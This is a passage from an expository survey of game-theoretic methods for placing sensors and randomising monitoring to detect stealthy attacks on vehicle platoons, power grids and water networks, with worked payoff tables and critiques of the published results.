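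A directed tree has a pure equilibrium only if it is a single path. If the payoff is 0, the defender can raise it to 1 by moving the sensor to the attacked node. If the payoff is 1, the attacker can lower it to 0 by moving to any node whose disturbances do not reach the sensor. The attacker has no such node only if disturbances from every node reach the sensor, which is the full-coverage condition again. In a directed tree, this requires all the nodes to lie on a single path with the sensor at its far end.

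### A line of vehicles

Lines are convenient to analyse and also occur in practice. In a platoon, vehicles drive in a row, and each adjusts its speed to keep a set distance from its neighbours. Pirani and colleagues prove that if the leading vehicle is at one end, the game has a pure equilibrium for any number f of attacks and the same number of sensors.

With two-way communication, the attacker takes the f vehicles nearest the leader and the defender puts sensors on the f farthest away. On a line, the number of shared links is the smaller of the two distances from the leader. The payoff is the largest singular value of the f-by-f table selected by the two choices. If the table has no negative entries, this value never falls when an entry rises. Moving an attack farther from the leader never lowers an entry, so it does not help the attacker. Moving a sensor closer to the leader never raises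 an entry, so it does not help the defender.

With one-way communication, both sides choose the f vehicles farthest from the leader. A disturbance affects only the vehicles behind the attacked one, so the attacker targets the back, where a disturbance reaches few vehicles. The defender puts sensors there because disturbances from anywhere ahead reach the last vehicles.

For a leader with four followers, two attacks and two sensors, the equilibrium payoff is √10 (about 3.16) with two-way communication and about 1.62 with one-way communication, apart from a constant that depends on the vehicles' controllers. Pirani and colleagues conclude that two-way communication is more secure. This is true in the sense that attacks show up more strongly, but the payoff does not measure damage, and a disturbance that reaches more sensors also reaches more vehicles.

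Pirani and colleagues describe sensors that measure each vehicle's speed, but their payoff formula gives the shift in its position. A steady extra push eventually changes the gaps between vehicles but not their speeds, so a speed sensor would register almost nothing. For slow attacks, the matrix for speed readings is roughly the position matrix multiplied by a small common factor, so the equilibrium placements are probably the same for speed sensors, though the signal is much weaker.

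### Two attacks on a branching network

When the network branches, a pure equilibrium is no longer guaranteed for larger budgets. In the small network in the table, with two-way links, two attacks and two sensors, the attacker wants to hit node 1 and a side node without a sensor. This makes all four relevant entries 1 and the payoff 2. The defender can then move a sensor to the attacked side node, which raises one entry to 2 and the payoff to about 2.62. The attacker switches to another side node without a sensor, and the cycle repeats because two sensors cannot occupy three side nodes. With only two side nodes, the defender could put a sensor on each, and a pure equilibrium would exist.

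Pirani and colleagues offer the one-way version of this network as another counterexample. They argue that both players restrict themselves to the three side nodes, where the table is an identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. They say that such a game has no equilibrium.

Under the paper's own payoff, however, this example does have a pure equilibrium. Two attacks and two sensors placed on three side nodes must overlap on at least one. The largest singular value is 1 whether they overlap on one node or two, so all these placements give the same payoff. Neither player gains by using node 1, because attacking it makes the attack more visible and a sensor there detects nothing from the side nodes. The counterexample works with a fourth side node, since the attacker can then avoid both sensors and reduce the payoff to 0. The paper's general conclusion that a tree may or may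 not have a pure equilibrium with more than one attack and sensor still holds.

### When a sensor only limits the damage

A sensor often limits an attack without stopping it. Nguyen, Anand and colleagues study such a case on the standard 14-bus power grid in *Optimal Detector Placement in Networked Control Systems under Cyber-attacks* (2023). The attacker disturbs the input at one bus, and the defender places a detector at one bus to protect bus 12. The payoff is the output-to-output gain multiplied by the alarm threshold, with the detector's residual as the monitored output.

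The defender can usefully place a detector only at bus 6 or bus 13, because no other choice keeps the payoff finite against every attack. Nguyen and colleagues find that a detector fixed at bus 13 caps the payoff at 4.39, while the best fixed attack, on bus 3, guarantees 2.62. Because these values differ, the game has no pure equilibrium.

Neither player uses bus 3 in the mixed equilibrium, even though it is the attacker's safest fixed target. The attacker mixes buses 6 and 13 instead. The published maxima, minima and probabilities imply these payoffs:

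| Attacker's gain | Detector at bus 6 | Detector at bus 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on bus 6 | 2.31 | 4.39 |
| Attack on bus 13 | 4.74 | 2.07 |

Placing the detector at the attacked bus cuts the damage roughly in half, which is enough to make the attacker move and start the same cycle as in the two-route game. The value with randomising is 3.38, and the best fixed plan allows 30 per cent more damage than that. This gap is large enough to matter, unlike the one in the earlier case of the barely critical components.

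### The same network at two levels of risk

All these results assume that both players know the system exactly. *A Zero-Sum Game Framework for Optimal Sensor Placement* drops that assumption. Its example is a network of ten nodes in which each link has a nominal strength of 10 and a true strength within 0.5 of that. The worst damage an undetected attack can do depends on the true strengths, which neither player knows.

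The paper uses value-at-risk, a measure common in finance, to get one number for each cell of the payoff matrix. The players choose a risk level β between 0 and 1. The payoff is the smallest number that the damage stays at or below with probability at least 1 − β. At β = 0.08, for example, the damage exceeds the payoff in at most 8 per cent of cases. A smaller β therefore describes more cautious planning and produces larger payoffs.

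The protected node is node 5, and only a monitor at node 2 or node 6 keeps the payoff finite. At β = 0.08 the game has a saddle point, with the attack at node 10 and the monitor at node 6. No other attack does more damage against that monitor, and moving the monitor to node 2 would let the same attack do more damage.

At β = 0.15 the saddle point is gone. The payoffs that matter are now:

| Attacker's gain | Monitor at node 2 | Monitor at node 6 |
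|---|---|---|
| Attack on node 1 | 1.4603 | 1.4856 |
| Attack on node 10 | 1.5550 | 1.4803 |

If the defender monitors node 2, the attacker chooses node 10. The defender then monitors node 6, the attacker switches to node 1, the defender returns to node 2, and the cycle repeats. The network is the same as before, but the players now ignore the most extreme 15 per cent of cases instead of 8 per cent. With the monitor at node 6, this change makes the attack on node 1 worse for the defender than the attack on node 10, and that reversal alone removes the saddle point.

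The defender gains very little by randomizing, though. In the mixed equilibrium the defender still monitors node 6 about 95 per cent of the time, and the value of the game is about 1.4843. If the defender always monitors node 6, the worst-case loss is 1.4856, less than 0.1 per cent higher.

The reversal may also be due to sampling error. The payoffs come from 450 randomly drawn versions of the network. By the paper's bound, a sample of that size estimates a probability to within 0.06, with at least 92 per cent confidence. The result at a nominal risk level of 0.08 could therefore belong to a true level anywhere from 0.02 to 0.14, and the result at 0.15 to one from 0.09 to 0.21. These ranges overlap, and the two payoffs that determine whether there is a saddle point differ by less than half a per cent. The example shows convincingly that a saddle point can depend on the risk level, but not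 that this network loses its saddle point between those two levels.

### How rare saddle points are in random tables

Suppose somebody filled a payoff matrix with random numbers. A. J. Goldman worked out in 1957 how likely it is to have a saddle point, as Cover (1966), in *The Probability That a Random Game Is Unfair*, recounts. For m rows and n columns, the probability is

m! n! / (m + n − 1)!,

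provided that the entries are independent and come from the same continuous distribution.

The formula follows from counting. A cell and the rest of its row and column contain m + n − 1 numbers, which can fall in (m + n − 1)! equally likely orders. The cell is a saddle point if the other m − 1 numbers in its column are smaller and the other n − 1 numbers in its row are larger. That happens in (m − 1)!(n − 1)! of the orders. A table without ties has at most one saddle point, so adding up the probabilities for all mn cells gives the formula.

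| Size of table | Probability of a saddle point |
|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 by 3 | 1/5 |
| 6 by 6 | 1/77, or about 1.3% |
| 10 by 10 | about 1 in 9,200 |

Cook (2020) checked the second of these in *Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints* by generating 10,000 random tables, of which 19.97 per cent had a saddle point.

Saddle points are so rare because the players' interests are opposed. Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, looked at random games in which each player's payoffs are independent of the other's. As such games grow, the probability of at least one pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. The formula he credits to Goldberg, Goldman and Newman gives about 70 per cent for two players with six choices each. Dresher hoped that pure equilibria would be common, because decision-makers dislike leaving a decision to chance,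 but he notes that they are not common in zero-sum games.

The 1.3 per cent chance of a saddle point in a random six-by-six game does not apply to security games, because their payoffs are not random. The five-bus market has a table of that size, but its 36 cells contain only ten different numbers, and each column has a zero by design. Games built this way never have a saddle point, whatever the damage figures, as long as every unprotected meter allows some damage.

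Structure can also help the defender. The theorem of Pirani and colleagues guarantees a saddle point when the table's rows and columns stand for the nodes of a tree with two-way links and the reference node has a single neighbour. A random table with 100 rows and 100 columns has practically no chance of having one.

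## Randomised protection and how it is computed

When no fixed plan is an equilibrium, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to draw a complete plan at random from a probability distribution. Each plan lists every place that gets a sensor, or every meter to secure, so a defender with ten sensors draws one set of ten places and puts a sensor at each.

The list of plans can be very long, so researchers often summarise it by protection probabilities, like those for the four meters in the five-bus market. If σ(D) is the probability of drawing plan D, the protection probability of place v is

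ρ(v) = Σ σ(D), summed over the plans D that contain v.

When every plan uses b sensors, the protection probabilities of all the places add up to b.

Two lotteries can have the same protection probabilities and still protect a system differently. Suppose a component is visible from two places, and each place has a sensor half the time. The defender always sees the component if the two places take turns, sees it three quarters of the time if the two are drawn independently, and sees it only half the time if both places always have their sensors at the same time. Protection probabilities determine how well a lottery protects the system only if each component is visible from one place and the attacker hits one component at a time. They were not enough in the five-bus market, where the attacker corrupts two meters at once.

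### A formula for components of unequal criticality

Milošević and colleagues solve their sensor-placement game exactly for networks in which no component can be monitored from more than one place. Each component has a criticality w, a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures the loss from an undetected attack on it. They suggest setting w through an ordinary risk assessment, based on the money lost, the harm to the system's operation, or both.

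Only the most critical component at each place matters. A sensor detects an attack on any component it monitors, so an attacker who is going to strike at a place may as well hit the component worth most. Number the places so that these top criticalities run from largest to smallest, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ, and suppose the defender spreads b sensors over the first p places. Each of those places must offer the attacker the same expected gain V, so wⱼ(1 − ρⱼ) = V, which means

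ρⱼ = 1 − V/wⱼ.

The protection probabilities must add up to b, and solving for V gives

V = (p − b)/(1/w₁ + 1/w₂ + … + 1/wₚ).

The right p is the largest one for which V is no greater than wₚ. A larger p would require a negative probability somewhere.

The attacker hits the top component at place j with a probability proportional to 1/wⱼ. Every place the defender leaves empty then adds the same amount to the expected loss. With b sensors, at least p − b of the p places stay empty, so the expected loss is at least V. The defender's probabilities also keep the expected loss to at most V, so the two strategies form an equilibrium and V is the value of the game.

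Take three components with criticalities 1, 0.5 and 0.25, each visible from its own place. With one sensor, p = 3 would give V = 2/7, which is more than 0.25, so the third place drops out. With p = 2, V is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. (This is the earlier game with three meters and one guard, with every loss halved.) A second sensor changes the picture considerably:

| Criticality | Protection, one sensor | Attack, one sensor | Protection, two sensors | Attack, two sensors |
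|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| Value of the game | 1/3 | | 1/7 | |

To get the two-sensor protection probabilities, the defender covers the first and second places with probability 4/7, the first and third with probability 2/7, and the second and third with probability 1/7.

### Critical components that attackers avoid

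With one sensor, the attacker hits the second component twice as often as the first, although the first is worth twice as much. The reason is the same as in the game with two meters and one guard. If the attacker hit each component half the time, the defender would keep the sensor on the first, and the attacker's expected gain would fall from 1/3 to 1/4.

Both sides ignore the third component because it is worth less to the attacker than the value of the game, even when it is unwatched. Milošević and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model in which all components are equally critical and the defender watches each one at least some of the time.

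They find the same threshold when components are visible from several places and the defender has one sensor. The defender can leave a component unwatched if its criticality is no greater than the value of the game, but must sometimes watch every component above that level. Extra sensors lower the value, so components that were safe to ignore can become targets. In the table, adding a second sensor raises the least critical component's share of attacks from zero to more than half.

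The threshold makes the attack probabilities very sensitive to small changes in criticality. With one sensor, the attacker never hits the third component if its criticality is 0.33, but aims about half of all attacks at it if its criticality is 0.34. Few risk assessments are accurate to 0.01. The same change barely affects the defender, who moves the sensor to the third component 1 per cent of the time and faces an expected loss of 0.337 instead of 0.333. The model is therefore much more reliable for deciding where to put sensors than for predicting where attacks will come.

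### Equipment that cannot move

Much protection is fixed in place, which limits the use of randomisation. A utility that has built a steel enclosure around one meter cannot choose another at random the next day, and an attacker who finds the enclosure can plan around it. With one sensor and component criticalities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the best fixed position is on the most critical component. The attacker can then cause a loss of 0.5, which is 50% more than the expected loss under the mixed strategy.

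Drawing the protected meters at random once, before installation, has some value, because an attacker who knows only the probabilities expects no more than 1/3 from the first attack. But this protection lasts only while the result of the draw stays secret, and the outcome of each attack reveals something about it.

One reply is to randomise people's work instead of the fixed equipment. *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels* (Milošević, Dahan and colleagues, 2023) proposes turning the mixed strategy into a random schedule of daily inspections by utility or security staff. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (McCann and Dahan, 2023) considers flow and pressure sensors that workers can move from one access point to another.

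The defender can also leave the sensors in place and randomise which of several directions each one faces, as in *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi, 2025). This suits security cameras but is of little use for a chlorine probe, which can only test the water that flows past it.

A third possibility is to randomise software. A moving-target defence changes a system's settings at random so that the attacker cannot rely on knowing them. Some versions switch between sensors, which can make the control system work less well. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) randomises only the alarm threshold. The alarm is outside the control loop, so changing its threshold does not directly affect how the system runs.

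A tight threshold limits what an attacker can do unnoticed but causes more false alarms. Suppose a small attack does 2 units of damage and passes under either threshold, while a large one does 6 but passes only under the loose threshold. False alarms cost 3 units under the tight threshold and 1 under the loose one. The defender's total costs are:

| Defender's cost | Tight threshold | Loose threshold |
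|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 5 | 3 |
| Large attack | 3 | 7 |

A defender who always uses the tight threshold can lose up to 5, and one who always uses the loose threshold can lose up to 7. Using the loose threshold with probability 1/3 and the tight one otherwise reduces the expected loss to 4.33, whichever attack the attacker chooses. The game is not strictly zero-sum, because the attacker gains nothing from false alarms. However, the attacker also cannot change how much the defender loses to false alarms, so these losses do not affect which attack is best.

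Umsonst and colleagues also allow for a defender who does not know what the attacker wants. The defender assigns a probability to each possible aim and to there being no attacker, and a linear program then finds the best mix of thresholds. They concede that even changing thresholds can be costly in a large safety-critical system, so operators will not do it often. Their model therefore assumes that an attack begins and ends between two changes.

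These replies apply to portable sensors, steerable cameras and software settings, but not to the steel enclosure, which stays in place. They also leave open how often to redraw. If the sensor watches a component with probability 1/3 each day, drawn independently, a five-day attack has only a 13 per cent chance of escaping detection, compared with 67 per cent for a one-day attack. The placement game of Milošević and colleagues cannot be used to compare this benefit of redrawing with the cost of moving sensors, because it models one attack against one draw and includes no moving cost.

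### Covers and packings

The closed-form solution fails when components are visible from several places and the defender has several sensors. Linear programming still works in principle, but placing 150 sensors among 1,332 possible places gives more than 10²⁰⁰ plans. An approximate solution can start from two simpler objects.

A set cover is a set of places from which sensors would monitor every component. If the smallest cover has n\* places, the defender can rotate b sensors around it so that each place has a sensor with probability b/n\*. Every component is then visible at least that often, so the expected loss is at most

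w_max(1 − b/n\*),

where w_max is the highest criticality in the network.

A set packing is a set of components of which no single sensor can monitor two. If the largest packing has m\* components, an attacker who picks one of them at random knows that b sensors can catch at most b of the m\* possible attacks. When m\* is at least b, this guarantees an expected gain of at least

w_min(1 − b/m\*),

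where w_min is the lowest criticality. If all components are equally critical and n\* equals m\*, the two bounds meet and the strategies are an exact equilibrium. Milošević and colleagues report that n\* and m\* are often equal or close in practice.

In the earlier network with seven components and four places, places 1 and 3 form a smallest cover, and components 1 and 4 form a largest packing. If every component has criticality 1, a defender with one sensor does best to split the sensor's time equally between places 1 and 3, and the value of the game is 1/2.

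The rotation ignores criticality, which can make the expected loss much higher than necessary. In the earlier version of this network, where components 1 and 2 have criticality 0.1 and the others 1, splitting the time equally allows an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.091 under the best mixed strategy. A defender can often do better by covering only the most critical group, and Milošević and colleagues prove a bound for this approach when the other components are sufficiently less critical.

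### Building the strategy one plan at a time

Column generation finds an exact equilibrium without writing down the whole payoff matrix. It starts with a few plans, solves the small game they define, and looks for the defender's best reply to the attacker's mixed strategy in that game. If the reply would lower the expected loss, the method adds it as a new column and repeats the process until no plan would lower the loss. The solution at that point is an equilibrium of the full game.

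In the example with criticalities 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and one sensor, the process starts with a single plan, which puts the sensor at place 1. The attacker hits component 2 and gains 0.5, and the defender's best reply is to put the sensor at place 2. With both plans available, the small game has value 1/3, and the attacker hits components 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Moving the sensor to place 3 against that attack would raise the loss to 2/3, so the process stops without adding that plan.

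Eghtesad and colleagues expanded the payoff matrix of their traffic game in a similar way, but they used a neural network to find replies, and it could miss better ones. In the placement game, finding a best reply is an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each place and each component, however many sensors the defender has. Standard software can solve this problem exactly for fairly large networks.

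Milošević and colleagues tested the method on the 1,332-node benchmark water network mentioned earlier and on a smaller one with 964 nodes. A sensor at a node would detect contaminants from every source whose water flowed through that node. Finding an exact equilibrium took at most 1,180 seconds, but the time rose quickly with the number of sensors. The researchers expect the method to become inefficient beyond several thousand nodes.

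A defender can also stop column generation before it reaches an exact equilibrium. On the larger network with 150 sensors, the rotation around a smallest cover allowed a worst-case expected loss of about twice the value of the game. After 700 rounds of column generation, the loss fell to 1.11 times the value. This took 391 seconds, about a third of the time needed to compute an exact equilibrium.

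The criticalities and flow pattern in these tests were simpler than in a real city. Milošević and colleagues drew the criticalities at random, although they note that the number of people a contaminant would reach is a natural measure. They also gave each pipe one direction of flow, whereas flow in some real pipes reverses as demand changes. The tests are good evidence about computing time, but weaker evidence about how well such a plan would protect a town.

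### Three methods compared

In the 2023 paper, Milošević and colleagues replace criticality with a security level, which measures the effort an attacker needs to compromise a component. Monitoring a component raises its level to 1, and the defender tries to maximise the lowest expected level in the network. The closed-form solution still applies, with one minus the security level used as the criticality.

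The new method improves on the plain cover by taking account of the levels from the start. It solves one optimisation problem to choose which places to use, which components to leave unwatched and with what probability to put a sensor at each place. It then turns these probabilities into a lottery over plans, which needs at most one more plan than there are places in use. Finally, it uses set packings to calculate a ceiling on what any strategy can achieve, which the defender can use to judge how far from optimal the plan could be.

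They compared this covering method with column generation and with multiplicative weights, which simulates many rounds of the game. The simulated attacker starts by attacking every component with equal probability. In each round, the defender finds the best placement against the attacker's current probabilities, and the attacker then shifts probability away from the components that placement protects. The defender's final mixed strategy is to pick a round at random and use its placement. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds. On a Kentucky water network with 420 nodes and 496 pipes, guaranteeing a result within 0.1 of the best possible security level took 2,480 rounds, and guaranteeing one within 0.01 would take about 248,000.

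On that network, the covering method came within 3.6 per cent of the best security level on average. Column generation was about 100 times faster than multiplicative weights, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of sensors. The largest practical difference was that the covering method used at most 20 places, while the other two used up to 180.

A small percentage gap in security level can mean a larger percentage gap in expected loss. If the best possible level is 0.9, a plan 3.6 per cent below it reaches about 0.87, so the expected loss is 0.13 instead of 0.10. The 3.6 per cent is therefore not comparable with the 1.11 in the 2019 tests, which is a ratio of losses.

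The second test used a power grid with 2,383 buses, where an attacker could tamper with any of 1,042 loads and the defender could place protected sensors at 3,037 points. Each method had ten minutes to run. The table gives the gap from the best security level, the running time and the number of places used.

| Sensors | Covering method | Column generation | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
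| 50 | 0%, 2 s, 223 places | 0%, 71 s, 373 places | 0.3%, 228 s, 430 places |
| 150 | 0%, 13 s, 328 places | 1.1%, 600 s, 981 places | 0.4%, 303 s, 824 places |
| 250 | 0%, 174 s, 344 places | 15%, 600 s, 1,024 places | 0.3%, 581 s, 1,115 places |
| 300 | 0%, 39 s, 344 places | 24%, 600 s, 1,086 places | 0.3%, 591 s, 612 places |

The covering method's plan reached the upper bound in every case, which proves it was optimal. Multiplicative weights did far better than its guarantee. Column generation did worse than multiplicative weights, even though the two methods solve nearly the same problem in each round.

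Using fewer places weakens the objection about moving equipment. Rotating 300 sensors among 344 places leaves only 44 places empty at any time, so most sensors can stay put on most days. Column generation's unfinished plan spread the same 300 sensors over 1,086 places. A defender who wants less movement can cap the number of places, and the covering method will find the best plan it can within the cap. A covering plan that falls short of the ceiling can also serve as the starting point for either of the other methods.

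### Sensors that miss attacks

The placement games so far assume that a sensor detects every attack on the components it monitors. McCann and Dahan give each sensor an accuracy, the probability that it detects a given attack, and let the attacker attack several components at once. The payoff is the expected number of undetected attacks, so all components count equally. They find an exact solution for the case where each component can be monitored from only one location.

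In one example, five places monitor 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 components. The attacker can make ten attacks, and the defender has four sensors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The defender rotates the three most accurate sensors among the three places with the most components, using three arrangements that each have probability 1/3. An attack at any of those places therefore has an average detection probability of (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. The least accurate sensor stays at the fourth place.

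| Place | Components | Detection probability | Expected attacks | Expected undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The value of the game is 5.4 undetected attacks out of ten. The attacker spreads the attacks as evenly as the places allow, because a single good sensor could catch many attacks concentrated in one place. The two smallest places have too few components for an even share, so the attacker hits every component there.

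The defender again leaves part of the network unwatched, but for a different reason. In the game with unequal criticalities, the attacker has only one attack and gains more by using it elsewhere than on the unwatched component. Here the attacker has enough attacks to always use one on the unwatched component at place 5. The defender accepts that loss because a sensor there could catch only one attack, while elsewhere it could catch two or more.

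The defender does not always need to know the attacker's budget. McCann and Dahan prove that the same strategies are optimal for any number of attacks below a threshold, which is the number of places multiplied by the size of the smallest place. The threshold is five in this example, so a defender who is sure of facing fewer than five attacks can plan as if there were only one. In that case, the defender rotates all four sensors around all five places, which detects each attack with probability 0.4.

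For networks where components are visible from several places, an approximate method finds the smallest set of places that covers every component, assigns each component to one place in that set, and applies the exact solution to the result. On a Kentucky network with 420 possible places and 492 components, this took 0.11 seconds for any number of sensors from one to ten. Against a single attack, the resulting plans came close to the value of the game, but the gap widened as the number of sensors grew. The method treats each component as visible from only one place, so it misses chances to coordinate sensors whose views overlap.

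### Sensors that turn

In the 2025 scheduling game of Bhargav and colleagues, an intruder picks a path through connected regions, and the defender picks a direction for each sensor. Eight sensors with four possible directions each can be set in 65,536 ways. The payoff is the logarithm of the probability that every sensor misses the intruder, adjusted for the cost of each player's choice. If detections are independent, that probability is a product with one factor for each sensor's view of each region on the path, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

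Because the payoff is a sum, a version of multiplicative weights can keep separate weights for each sensor, 32 in all, instead of one weight for every joint setting. Against an intruder with 50 possible paths, this cut the running time for eight sensors from 365 seconds to 12. With five sensors, a linear program took 76 seconds and this method took 6.

A strategy that is optimal for the average logarithm need not minimise the chance that an intruder gets through, a drawback that Bhargav and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose that, against a certain path, one schedule misses the intruder with probability 0.1 every day, while another misses with probability 0.01 on half the days and always misses on the rest. The average logarithm of the miss probability is the same for both, but the second schedule misses about five times as often. Lin and colleagues, whose game is zero-sum only in a special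 case, average the probability itself and prove that finding the attacker's best reply to a mixed defence is then NP-hard.

### Learning how good the sensors are

A defender who does not know how reliable the sensors are cannot fill in the payoff matrix. Bhargav and colleagues propose learning the detection rates during play. In each round, the defender estimates them from past detections and misses, solves the game with those estimates, draws a setting from the resulting mixed strategy and records the outcome.

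Regret is the total amount by which the defender, not knowing the detection rates, does worse than the value of the true game. If all sensors share one unknown detection rate, regret after T rounds grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor. The average regret per round then shrinks like 1/√T, so 100 times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth. When the sensors differ, the defender also has to try settings that reveal more about the less familiar sensors. The bound on regret then grows with the number of sensors, but not with the far larger number of joint settings.

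In simulations with identical sensors and a true detection rate of 0.8, total regret over 1,000 rounds grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as expected from the theory. Regret was higher when the intruder played the equilibrium strategy than when the intruder chose paths at random.

After each round, the method requires the defender to know which path the intruder took and which sensors missed, even if no alarm sounded. Real defenders often lack this information. Forensic work may reveal it after a break-in, but a successful intrusion may never be discovered. A thousand intrusions is also far more than most utilities will ever face. The defender's own staff could stage enough intrusions and record the missing information, so the method looks better suited to testing sensors than to learning from real attacks.

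### Mounting once and aiming often

In *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, 2026), the defender chooses once where to mount the sensors, since the positions are hard to change, and then draws their directions at random every day or every hour. The value of the direction game measures how good a set of mounting positions is. Here a larger value is better for the defender, because the payoff is minus the logarithm of the probability of missing the intruder.

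Trying every set of positions takes too long, so a greedy algorithm adds sensors one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the value most. This works well when each extra sensor helps less than the one before, but that may not hold when guarding against an intruder. If there are two separate routes and each sensor can watch only one, the first sensor adds nothing, because the intruder takes the other route, while a second sensor on that other route adds a lot.

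Bhargav and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee with a correction for such cases. With B sensors,

v(greedy) ≥ ½[v(best) − (B − 1)ε],

where v is the value of the direction game and ε measures how badly the pattern of shrinking gains can fail. Their general formula for ε is so cautious that the guarantee is empty for two or more sensors. It puts ε at no less than twice the best possible value, so the right-hand side is negative, and v can never be negative anyway. They acknowledge that the formula is conservative and find much smaller values of ε in their simulations.

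The evidence for the greedy approach therefore comes from those simulations. They compared greedy placement with an exhaustive search in a model building with nine rooms and 50 possible paths for the intruder, using a pool of six sensors and budgets of one to five. The greedy placements achieved 92 per cent of the best value on average and matched it in more than half the cases. Choosing both positions and directions strategically also worked better than choosing either at random.

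## When the defender must choose first

In the matrix games so far, neither side sees the other's choice. But a utility that bolts sensors to its pipes chooses before the attacker does, and the attacker may be able to inspect the sensors before striking. A game with this order of moves is called a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. Going first may put the defender at no disadvantage or a large one, depending on whether the attacker sees only the probabilities the defender assigns to its possible plans or also the plan drawn from them.

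### Seeing the odds and seeing the plan

Suppose the defender announces a mixed strategy q, and the attacker learns every probability but not the outcome of the draw. The attacker then chooses the attack with the largest expected gain, so the defender announces the q that makes this gain as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the expected loss is then V, the value of the game with simultaneous choices. Announcing the probabilities therefore does not increase the defender's expected loss in a finite zero-sum game, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) traces the result to von Neumann's 1928 theorem. For finite games in general, zero-sum or not, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy generally does at least as well as in the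 simultaneous game.

An attacker who sees the plan itself can always pick the best reply to it. If the defender randomises, the expected loss is an average of the plans' worst-case losses, which is never below the smallest of them. The defender therefore does best with the fixed plan that has the lowest worst-case loss. Being seen raises the defender's loss from V to that amount.

| Defender's expected loss | Mixed strategy, draw hidden | Best fixed plan, visible | Same mixed strategy, draw visible |
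|---|---|---|---|
| Two meters and one guard | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Five-bus market (MW) | 1.92 | 3.21 | 4.24 |

The last column is the worst because the equilibrium mix includes plans that are safe only while they stay secret. In the two-meter game, the guard spends a third of the time at the less valuable meter, and an attacker who sees the guard there attacks the more valuable one.

Attackers often learn the draw only some of the time, for instance from an insider. If the attacker in the two-meter game sees the guard's position with probability r, the equilibrium mix has an expected loss of 2(1 + r)/3. If r is less than one half, this loss is below 1 and no other strategy does better. If r is more than one half, the defender should leave the guard at the more valuable meter.

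### Visible sensors on a tree

Pirani and colleagues let the defender place sensors first when their game has no pure equilibrium. The payoff is again the L2 gain from the attack to the sensors, so the defender wants it to be large and solves

max over C of min over B of σ_max(C L_g⁻¹ B).

This problem always has a solution because there are finitely many sensor placements and the attacker has a best reply to each, so the defender can pick the placement with the best outcome. A pure equilibrium would also require that the defender not want to move the sensors after seeing the attacker's reply.

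In the earlier network with three side nodes, two-way links, two attacks and two sensors, the best fixed and visible placement gives the defender a payoff of 2. A defender who draws two of the three side nodes at random and hides the result gets an expected payoff of 2.41. The defender therefore loses about a sixth of that payoff by having to use a visible placement.

Checking every pair of choices is slow. With three attacks and three sensors on 100 nodes, each side has 161,700 options, which makes about 26 billion pairs. On a tree, Pirani and colleagues avoid most of this work by listing the routes from the reference node to the ends of the branches, counting a node that several routes share towards only one of them. As in a platoon with two-way communication, the attacker fills each route from the end nearest the reference node, and the defender fills it from the far end. Each side only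 has to decide how many nodes to use on each route. With four routes, each side can divide its three attacks or sensors in at most 20 ways, which leaves at most 400 pairs to compare, however long the routes are.

The saving depends on having few routes. In a star, where every node connects directly to the reference node, each route has one node and the method saves nothing. The method also works for one-way links, except that the attacker then fills the routes from the far end too.

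When the defender moves first, the game's value on any tree is at least as high with two-way links as with one-way links. Wherever the one-way entry is 1, the routes from the attacked node and the sensor to the reference node share at least one link, so the two-way entry is at least 1. Every pairing of attacks and sensors is therefore at least as visible with two-way links. In the small network above, the value is 2 with two-way links and 1 with one-way links.

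A similar comparison shows where the reference vehicle of a platoon should drive. Pirani and colleagues prove that, with two-way communication, the value is at least as high with this vehicle at the end of the line as anywhere else. A reference vehicle in the middle splits the line in two. With two followers on each side, two attacks and two sensors, the defender can guarantee a payoff of only 1, compared with the earlier 3.16 when all four followers are on the same side. But they also cite earlier work in which changing the reference vehicle's position makes a platoon more robust to communication disturbances, so a designer may have to choose between that robustness and a higher game value.

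### Several monitors and an unknown target

Visibility alone does not measure harm. Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev (2023), in *Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Attacks*, keep the order of moves but use the output-to-output gain, extended to several monitors. If the attacker disturbs node a to harm a target node ρ, and M is the set of monitored nodes, the damage is

J_ρ(a, M) = sup ‖y_ρ‖² subject to ‖y_m‖² ≤ δ_m for every m in M,

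where δ_m is the alarm threshold at monitor m. The defender does not know the target, so the payoff averages J over the possible targets, weighted by how likely each one is. The defender also pays for the sensors, which brings the attacker no gain, but this cost is constant once the number of sensors is fixed.

The average tends to understate the damage an attacker could do, because an attacker presumably knows which node is the target and could choose a pair of nodes for which the damage is far above average.

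The damage stays finite only if some monitor is at least as close to the attacked node as the target is. The target could be next to the attacked node, so every node must either have a monitor or be next to one. Graph theorists call such a set of monitors a dominating set. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, provided the designer tunes the local controllers suitably.

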